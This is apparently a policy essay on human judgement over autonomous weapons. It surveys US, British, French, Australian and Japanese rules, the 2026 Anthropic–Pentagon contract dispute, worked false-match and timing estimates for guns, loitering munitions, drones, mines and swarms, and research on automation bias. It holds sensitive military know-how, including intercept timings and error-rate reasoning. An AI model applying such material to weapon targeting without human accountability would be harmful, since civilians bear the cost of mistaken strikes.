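Without a list, outsiders cannot tell how strict the procedure is. If the reviewers have never refused anything, they may be approving every project without proper scrutiny. Or the services may be redesigning or dropping weak projects because they expect a refusal, in which case the procedure works very well. A member of a defence committee might be able to tell which is true from the yearly reports.

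### The update ordered in 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive as the latest. The 2023 update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, but by early December there were no press reports that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 version appears to be still in force.

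A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper on human control with Paul Scharre and later helped write the Biden administration's policies, was less concerned. He told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change", and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, another former official, thought the deadline was tight.

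The order calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system operates and what results, "and take corrective action as needed". Applied literally to weapons, that requirement would be stricter than the present directive. A munition with no radio link would have difficulty meeting it, if its software counts as AI, because nobody can monitor or correct the munition after launch. Its maker could still use the words "as needed" to argue that it complies.

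*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could help, because officials and commentators use the existing categories loosely. Just Security, a legal forum, complained in July that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and argued for tightening the definitions without an overhaul. But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department can loosen it as easily as tighten it. Congress would hear about the change within 30 days, possibly after it had taken effect.

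### Britain, France, Australia and Japan

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets in its 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Under the policy, involvement can mean supervising a weapon live or setting its operating limits beforehand, so a commander who confines a munition to an area and a time may have met the standard. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

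JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook for dependable AI, published in November 2024, requires teams that develop or use AI to assess its ethical and safety risks and document what they find. Each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from higher up. Because the rules apply to AI rather than to weapons, they cover targeting software that the US Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but they may miss a munition that finds radars with simple signal matching. The rulebook is public, but outsiders cannot read the assessments made under it.

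In 2021 France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with only some autonomous functions. The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules of operation beyond the framework set for it and act without any assessment by the military command.

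That prohibition is real and easy to state, but like China's list of unacceptable features, it mostly excludes weapons no commander would want. The radar-hunting munition can't rewrite its own rules, so it is permitted, as is nearly everything armies are buying. Any constraint on these weapons has to come from the conditions, which take judgement to apply. The committee published its opinion, which is more than many countries do, but it does not decide on individual weapons, and the ministry does not publish its files on them.

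Australia's 2019 paper for the GGE describes a "system of control" that runs through a weapon's whole life, from design, testing and legal review to training, rules of engagement, targeting and evaluation after the attack, rather than resting on a single decisive moment. This is close to Merel Ekelhof's account of control spread across an organisation. Each stage leaves records that an investigator could use, but neither account sets a threshold at which weak control at one stage makes the whole system inadequate. Designers could leave out a radio link because they expect commanders to choose the area carefully, while commanders take less care because they assume the designers built in safeguards, and both would still have followed the system.

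Japan's approach is closer to the American one. In June 2025, its defence ministry issued guidelines for the responsible use of AI in research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending largely on whether the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan will not develop equipment it could not lawfully use, or fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. Because the guidelines govern research and development, they give less guidance on weapons that Japan buys ready-made, or on where commanders may send a weapon.

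| State | Who decides | On what evidence | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials, or the Deputy Secretary by waiver | Designs, tests, training and legal review | The directive; Congress also gets yearly reports and notice of waivers |
| Britain | Project teams and senior officers, higher up as risk grows | Documented assessments of ethics and safety | The policy and the rulebook |
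| France | The ministry, with advice from its ethics committee | Whether the weapon can leave the framework set by its commanders | The committee's opinion |
| Australia | Different officials and commanders at each stage | Tests, legal reviews, training and targeting records | The description of the system |
| Japan | Defence ministry reviewers | Risk category, legal and technical reviews | The guidelines |

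The last column is the weakest in every row. All five publish their rules in some form, but none routinely publishes its decision on a particular weapon. They have decent reasons to withhold these decisions, since an enemy who knew exactly what a munition treats as a radar could build a decoy. But a ministry could release its yearly number of refusals and waivers without revealing any target profile.

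### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to hold the Pentagon to contractual limits on the model's use. The department had begun using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new language, but it refused two days later.

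On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk", a finding that lets the government exclude a product from its systems. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

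The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who is in command. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as writing that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". An under secretary, Emil Michael, pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It told the court it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

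The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides disagreed about whether the department's own rules were enough, but given that statement, they may not have disagreed about any planned weapon.

US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons that pass review, and the department can waive the review or rewrite the directive, so those rules fall short of the prohibition Anthropic wanted. The directive is policy, and in places it is stricter than the law, so a use can be lawful without complying with it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Pentagon staff would still have had to follow the directive, but only while their superiors kept it. A contract term would have stayed in force after a change of policy, at least until the contract ended.

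A supplier is still not well placed to enforce human control. A company sees little of what happens in classified operations, and voters can't remove its executives. If it reads "lethal autonomous warfare" more broadly than the army does, the two may end up disagreeing in the middle of an operation. Its refusal also covers only its own product, so the department can buy from a competitor. The clause would have set a more definite limit than "appropriate levels of human judgment" does, but the people applying it would often have lacked the evidence they needed.

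Neither the clause nor the directive clearly covers using a language model to sift intelligence or suggest targets for a person to approve. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and the clause concerned autonomous warfare. The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and says humans make the final decisions.

The courts have disagreed. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the exclusion. On 27 August a district court in California set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it can do to a product, whatever its motives, and said it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's motives were noble. It also found that the department had acted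 because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also argued that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take it up, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since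 2018. Even a win for Anthropic would not settle how much human judgement Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons, since the case concerns procurement law, fair process and free speech.

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head may exempt a supplier for up to one year and must report the exemption to the White House in writing within 30 days. The 2023 directive, by contrast, sets no time limit on a waiver of the senior review for an autonomous weapon.

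## One standard applied to five kinds of weapon

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is hard to test against a real weapon because it names nothing measurable. The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS has more useful wording, which says that the people responsible for a weapon must be able to anticipate and limit its effects by restricting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. States later dropped the explicit mention of engagements, though for some weapons that limit matters more than the other three. An assessor can apply this wording with a stopwatch, a map and a test report to weapons as different as a ship's gun and a sea mine.

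### A ship's gun with seconds to fire

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that shoots at missiles that have got past a warship's other defences. One radar searches for incoming objects, another tracks the most urgent one, and the gun fires at it. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the system does all this automatically and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an older version, the Block 1, in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 m and engages them at 3,600 m, although its maximum effective range is 1,490 m.

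The crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off. On the newer Block 1B, operators also have control stations where they can identify a target visually before the gun fires, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*. Whether they have time depends on the target's speed. A speedboat doing 20 m/s would take about four and a half minutes to get from 9,100 m to 3,600 m, but a missile would take much less.

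A missile that skims the waves at 300 m/s will hit the ship 83 seconds after the ship's radar detects it at 25 km, roughly where it comes over the horizon. A missile at 1,000 m/s that the radar detects at 20 km will hit in 20 seconds. In both cases the crew has less time than that, because the system must first establish a track and compare it with friendly aircraft and airline routes, and the gun must start firing before the missile arrives. The table uses the Block 1's firing distance and assumes 5 seconds for detection and 10 for identification.

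| | 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 1,000 m/s, detected at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact | 83 s | 20 s |
| Interception, from 3,600 m inwards | 12 s | 3.6 s |
| Detection and tracking (assumed) | 5 s | 5 s |
| Identification (assumed) | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 56 s | about 1 s |

An officer with 56 seconds can study the screen, ask a colleague and refuse to fire, but one second is too short even to read the screen. Even against slow missiles, the officer may have much less than 56 seconds. If six arrive together and one person checks them in turn, each gets about nine seconds. If the ship's other sensors miss a slow missile and the first warning comes at 9,100 m, about three seconds remain. Singapore's objection that air-defence crews may have only seconds is correct for some attacks, but it doesn't justify removing the person from all of them.

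The limits on targets and area constrain this gun most, since it fires only at objects that approach the ship in a threatening way and only within a few kilometres. The time it spends in automatic mode matters too. A crew that leaves the mode on all week puts every friendly aircraft that passes at risk, and Patriot batteries did shoot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. A cap on engagements would be a bad idea, because a gun limited to two engagements would leave the ship defenceless against a third missile.

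People can also limit the gun's effects by choosing its ammunition. At sea it fires solid tungsten rounds, which can travel about 5,500 m. The US Army uses a land version to protect bases from mortar fire. According to NavWeaps, this version fires explosive bullets that destroy themselves, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly forces where misses would land.

### A munition that searches for hours

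The crew of a Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, has plenty of time before launch and no role afterwards. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, IAI, describes it as "fire and forget". IAI says crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Palladyne AI, a vendor, says a mission can last up to nine hours.

IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller munition with an endurance of one hour, the ability to abort an attack and try again, and a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. A buyer who chooses the larger weapon, with its nine-hour endurance, gets up to eight more hours of searching but gives up the operator's chance to intervene.

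A simple formula shows what longer searches do to the risk of hitting the wrong thing:

**Expected false matches = density of non-targets × area searched per hour × hours × chance of a false match**

A hypothetical munition, described here with illustrative numbers, uses a camera to look for military trucks. It searches 10 km² of farmland per hour for three hours, there are 2 civilian vehicles per km², and the software mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines for targets. It will examine 60 civilian vehicles and make 0.6 false matches on average. The chance that it gets all 60 right is 0.99^60, or 55%, so the chance of at least one false match is 45%.

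| Search | Non-targets examined | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 3 hours | 60 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Farmland, half an hour | 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Open sea, 3 hours, 0.01 objects per km² | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The 1% error rate is per vehicle examined, but a commander needs to know the rate per strike. Suppose the three-hour search also passes one real military truck, which the software would recognise nine times out of ten. The expected matches are 0.9 real and 0.6 false, so two in five are wrong. If the intelligence was mistaken and the area contains no military trucks, every match is wrong, however good the software is.

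A weapon that hunts radars should make fewer false matches than one that hunts trucks, because few civilian transmitters resemble a military radar. But the formula counts only mistaken identity. If a Harpy dives on a real radar parked beside a farmhouse, there is no false match, yet the blast may still kill the family inside. Restricting the target profile does not protect them, so their safety depends on the commander choosing an area without farmhouses and an operating time short enough that the radar and the local people are still roughly where the staff expected.

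### Errors that repeat, and what a cap does about them

The calculation assumes that somebody knows the error rate and that each error is independent of the rest. Neither assumption is safe.

Estimating the failure rate takes a lot of testing. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the first ten test launches of TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that steers a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres, all hit their designated targets. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 launches without a failure.

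The rate also changes once an enemy is involved. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage confuse recognition software, and that fog, snow and darkness weaken its sensors. The density of non-targets can change just as fast. If refugees driving into the farmland raise it from 2 vehicles per km² to 20, even the half-hour search examines 100 vehicles, and the chance of at least one false match rises from about 10% to 63%.

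Errors are not independent, because software that mistakes one vehicle for a target will probably make the same mistake with similar vehicles. In June 2026 the Pentagon tested drones that had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, says that some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. A defence official believed that the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. Human commanders rejected the targets.

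Truck-hunting software could make no errors on 99 missions and then mistake every vehicle for a target on the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The table compares this software with software whose errors are independent. In both cases, a weapon with enough ammunition to attack every match searches for three hours in an area without real targets.

| | Independent errors | Shared error |
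|---|---|---|
| Expected false matches per mission | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 45% | 1% |
| False matches on a bad mission | usually 1 or 2 | 60 |
| Expected wrong strikes with a cap of one engagement | 0.45 | 0.01 |

When errors are independent, a cap of one engagement reduces the expected wrong strikes by only a quarter. When the software repeats the same error, the cap reduces them by 98%, because the operator can look at the first pickup hit before the weapon attacks the other 59. The cap works only if they do look, because renewing permission automatically just slows the weapon down.

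Ordinary tests may easily miss a failure that occurs on one mission in a hundred, so a cap protects against the errors a commander is least likely to know about. This is a better argument for the cap than Norway's appeal to the commander's intentions.

### Drones that steer the last stretch

Many attack drones in Ukraine are flown by a pilot for nearly the whole flight and steer themselves only at the end, when jamming is worst. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a small module that gives ordinary drones this ability. The pilot moves a cursor over an object on the video feed, sees a magnified image of it in a pop-up window and selects "pixel lock". The software then tracks the object and flies the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

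The limit on targets provides nearly all the constraint, because a person has picked out one object and the drone can explode only once. The number of cars within 10 km hardly matters if the drone isn't looking for one. The risk is that the scene changes after the lock. Underdog's first versions covered up to 400 m on their own, but by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 m. At an illustrative speed of 20 m/s, that increases the time the drone flies on its own from 20 seconds to 100. In 100 seconds a person can walk about 140 m, which is far enough to reach the target before the drone does.

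The pilot can still intervene if the link holds. In a field test with an unarmed drone, a test pilot more than once let the software dive at a moving car and took back control just before impact. If jamming cuts the link, the lock is the last human decision, so the useful threshold for this weapon is the number of seconds between lock and impact. The lock may also fail. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris.

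The assessment changes when a weapon also searches for its targets. The Ukrainian firm ZIR sells a module that, according to CSIS, detects and locks onto targets from 1 km away and operates autonomously up to 3 km away. Its software distinguishes infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, among other things. A system needs to recognise civilian cars to avoid them, but recognising them also means that only a setting keeps them off the target list. ZIR is working on drones that fly to a specified zone and find and attack targets there without communication. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, relying on a map drawn by a human. For weapons like these, the map matters as much as the target profile.

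The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply convoys, may already belong in this category. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 report, quotes the analyst George Barros as saying that it can select a Russian truck without a connection to its pilot. Barros also said that the precise role of AI was unclear, and the manufacturer would not comment. If Barros is right about the selection, the exposure formula applies again, with road length replacing area. A drone with a 1% error rate that follows 50 km of road with one civilian truck per kilometre has about a 40% chance of at least one false match.

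The number of launches creates a further problem. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. If one strike in a thousand went wrong, there would be about ten wrong strikes in that period, even if a commander had good reason to approve every launch. Limits on a single attack don't account for that total, so someone higher in the chain of command has to monitor it.

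### Mines and moored torpedoes

A naval mine doesn't search for targets, because ships come to it. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, while an influence mine reacts to a ship's noise, its magnetic field or the change in water pressure as it passes. The US Navy's CAPTOR, now retired, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. Its electronics monitored the sound of passing vessels and filtered out surface ships. When the sound matched a submarine, they released the torpedo, which then homed in by itself.

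People make nearly all their decisions before they lay the mine. They choose the place and the target profile and, on many modern mines, set when the mine arms and shuts down. Afterwards they can warn ships or send minesweepers, but they usually can't switch it off.

For a weapon that stays in place, the risk of a mistake depends on how many ships pass rather than how much area it searches. Suppose that five merchant ships a day pass within range of an influence mine for 90 days, and that it mistakes one in a thousand for its target. Over 450 ships, the expected number of false matches is 0.45, and the chance of at least one is 36%. The mine is ten times as accurate as the imaginary truck hunter but almost as likely to make a mistake, because it operates for much longer. If it shuts down after 10 days, the chance falls to 5%. Accuracy doesn't help with a contact mine, which explodes under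 any ship that touches it.

The engagement limit doesn't further constrain a single mine, because it can explode only once. Some mines have a ship counter, which navies use to make minesweeping harder. A counter set to five lets four ships pass before the mine can react to the fifth, but it doesn't restrict whom the mine kills.

The law has treated drifting and moored mines differently since the Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines. The convention forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It sets no fixed time limit for moored mines, but states must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If states stop watching the mines, they must notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The drafters wrote a rule for drifting mines and a standard for moored ones,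 since applying the one-hour rule to both would in effect have banned moored mines.

The rolling text's deactivation measure is weaker. A mine whose battery runs out after a year arguably satisfies it, although a year is far too long in a busy strait.

### Swarms

In a swarm, drones exchange information and software divides the work among them. At a demonstration in Maryland described by InternetUA, an operator selected five patches of pixels on the image of a tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 m by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. In a live test in Florida, one operator sent three drones against three separate targets, according to Defense and Munitions. In both cases the operator chose what each drone would hit. These swarms are therefore several self-steering drones launched together, and the same limits suit them.

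More advanced swarms assign tasks themselves. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* (2026) software that picks the drone best placed to continue a mission while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Humans still control the set of targets, since the software changes only which drone goes and when. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports that in a test in Oklahoma, Shield AI's Hivemind software also changed routes and redistributed targets among drones in flight without human intervention. People can still anticipate the outcome if they have approved every target on the list. But if the drones may add targets they find on the way, the commander is again approving an area and a target profile, with several weapons searching at once.

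The Pentagon wants swarms that can search this way. Through its Swarm Forge programme, it is asking companies to show at least four aircraft carrying out "Find, Fix, Finish" missions together and autonomously, according to MeriTalk. The aircraft must also work under jamming. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the solicitation did not explicitly address the doctrinal issues facing the military. A defence official said that, for the June trials, a human commander confirms the choice of target.

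Confirming targets takes time, and swarms are growing. The drone-software company Auterion has flown two 11-drone swarms at once. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check each of 22 proposed targets, the last approval comes more than five minutes after the first, and by then the first target may have driven off or picked up passengers. TWZ reports plans for one operator to direct a swarm of LUCAS drones, which have a range of roughly 500 miles, so the targets might also be far apart.

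Agreement between drones in a swarm can also make an identification look more reliable than it is. Suppose one drone identifies a truck as military and a second confirms it. If each has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian truck for a military one, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given civilian truck once in 10,000 times. But if both run the same software and see the truck from a similar angle, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, and the rate could be close to one in 100. An operator who sees on the screen that both drones agree can't tell which figure applies.

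Jamming creates a similar problem for the engagement cap. If a commander allows a swarm of four drones one strike in total and the drones lose contact with each other, each may still record the strike as unused, and all four may attack. To make the cap hold whatever happens to the network, the commander has to assign the strike to a particular drone before launch. Armies may resist this because it is less flexible.

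Testing can't replace fixed limits of this sort. A swarm of ten drones can lose members in more than a thousand combinations, the software may divide the work differently each time, and nobody will test them all. A boundary, a time limit and an allotment of strikes cap the damage if each drone enforces them by itself, even when nobody can predict how the group will behave.

### Learning during an attack

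Most of these calculations use an error rate that testers measured beforehand. If the software keeps learning during the attack, that rate may no longer describe the weapon. Suppose the truck hunter starts with an error rate of 1%, but misleading examples early in the flight raise it to 5% before it examines its 60 vehicles. The expected number of false matches is then 3, and the chance of at least one is 95%, although the weapon searches the same area for the same three hours.

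CSIS expects learning to help drones adapt to enemy tactics, though it says the systems now used in Ukraine do only basic recognition and tracking. Learning may well improve accuracy on average, but the commander judged the attack lawful based on the old software, and nobody has tested the new version.

The December rolling text bars weapons from changing their own mission parameters, and expressly includes changes made through real-time learning. This clearly covers a drone that extends its own search area, but less clearly covers software that keeps the same area, hours and target list while becoming worse at recognising trucks. Freezing the recognition software during an attack would close the gap, and engineers could retest any update before the next attack. Inspectors could check fairly easily that the software had not changed by comparing it before and after a test flight.

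### What can be common to all five

| Weapon | Last point at which a person can usually act | Most useful limits | Least useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Just before firing, or when switching on the automatic mode | Target behaviour, area, time in automatic mode | Number of engagements |
| Radar hunter | Launch | Area and duration | Number per munition, which is always one |
| Self-steering drone | Lock, or just before impact if the link holds | The chosen target and the seconds after lock | Area |
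| Mine or moored torpedo | Laying | Duration and location | Number per mine, which is always one |
| Swarm | Approval of the targets or the search | Strikes allotted to each drone, area | Duration, if flights are short |

Users of all five weapons can meet the same basic duty. Before activation, someone has to set the target profile, the area and the time, decide whether to cap the number of engagements, and estimate what else the weapon might hit. Two assessors could agree on whether that person did so, and they could settle most disputes by checking the mission file. Restricting the target profile also makes sense for all five weapons, but it offers little protection when a weapon can't apply the profile, as with a contact mine.

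The limits have to differ from weapon to weapon. A universal maximum of one hour would rule out moored mines and needlessly restrict the ship's gun, but it would give a swarm plenty of time to destroy every vehicle in a village. Requiring a person to approve each target works for the self-steering drone but not for defence against the fastest missiles.

States could instead set one ceiling on expected false matches and derive each weapon's time limit from it. With a ceiling of 0.1, the illustrative truck hunter may search farmland for half an hour or open sea for 100 hours, and the mine may stay live for 20 days. The advantage is that the time limits differ for a stated reason, rather than because each army picks its own. But this approach counts a false match with an empty van the same as one with a crowded ferry, and it leaves out bystanders near a genuine target. Commanders might also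 treat 0.1 as an allowance, although IHL requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets even when errors are rare. The ceiling would be of little use for the ship's gun, because a captain who holds fire to avoid a mistake may lose the ship.

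## How automation bias weakens human judgement

Some weapons depend on a person who approves each target or can call off an attack. That person may have full authority to refuse but almost never use it, because people tend to accept a machine's output, or overlook what it omits, even with contrary evidence in front of them. Where this automation bias is strong, an army can have a human approve every strike and still carry out exactly the strikes its software proposed.

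### Errors of commission and omission

Suppose software marks military vehicles in drone video and an officer approves or rejects each mark. The software marks a milk tanker as a rocket launcher, and the officer approves the strike although the video plainly shows what it is. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice like this an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the software might correctly mark a rocket launcher but not the ambulance parked behind it, and an officer who would have spotted the ambulance in unmarked video approves the strike without noticing it.

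Complacency means checking less than the task requires. An officer who no longer enlarges the picture before approving is complacent even on days when every mark is correct, and will probably make both kinds of error once the software fails.

Requiring approval for each target does less to prevent errors of omission, where an officer misses something the software didn't flag, than errors of commission, where the officer follows a wrong recommendation. The officer has to approve only what the software has flagged as a target, so an ambulance the software hasn't flagged can go unnoticed. The legal duty to cancel an attack when excessive harm becomes apparent doesn't help much either, because an officer who is waiting for an alarm will notice little without one.

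Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave an early laboratory demonstration of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They counted the mistakes people made on a simulated flight, either by themselves or with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students using a basic simulator, and half of them had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who relied on their instruments alone did better. The participants were not pilots and faced no real danger, but the result still challenges the assumption that a person with a good machine must outperform a person alone.

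### Why people stop checking

Workload is one cause. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who also has to answer the radio and track friendly aircraft will look least at the task that seems to need no help, which is partly sensible.

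An operator with only a few seconds to decide can accept or refuse a recommendation but can't check it, and refusing feels dangerous when the screen shows an incoming missile.

A machine's good record also makes people less careful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, quotes Jon McNeill, who was Tesla's president when he tested its Autopilot in 2016. He said he got "so comfortable" that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

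Better software may therefore improve the final result less than engineers expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a program gets 5 targets in 100 wrong and a wary operator catches four of them, so one wrong target gets through. Engineers then reduce the program's errors to 1 in 100. The operator now rarely sees a mistake and catches only a fifth of them, so 0.8 wrong targets per hundred get through. The software makes 80% fewer errors, but only 20% fewer wrong targets get through, because the operator now catches 0.2 per hundred instead of four.

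Operators' skills also fade. Officers operating the Patriot air-defence system had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing.

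Unclear responsibility makes automation bias worse. An analyst may pass on a doubtful target because an officer still has to approve it, and the officer may approve it because the analyst has already looked at it. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the automation didn't flag and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. A second approver may add much less protection than an army expects.

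### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

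People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

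These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance, not error. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale represents few people. But there is some sign that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the accurate use of advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

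In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with an AI adviser and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

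They cautiously credit military education, but the comparison between cadets and the public has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser said to be extensively tested. The adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this. The cadets also took the test without being tired, under fire or answerable for a death.

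Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in training, but testing made almost no difference to the public. The cadets seem to have considered how good the advice was likely to be, as an army would want. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice in general, which an army wouldn't get rid of by replacing the software with a human analyst.

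### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The Patriot sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

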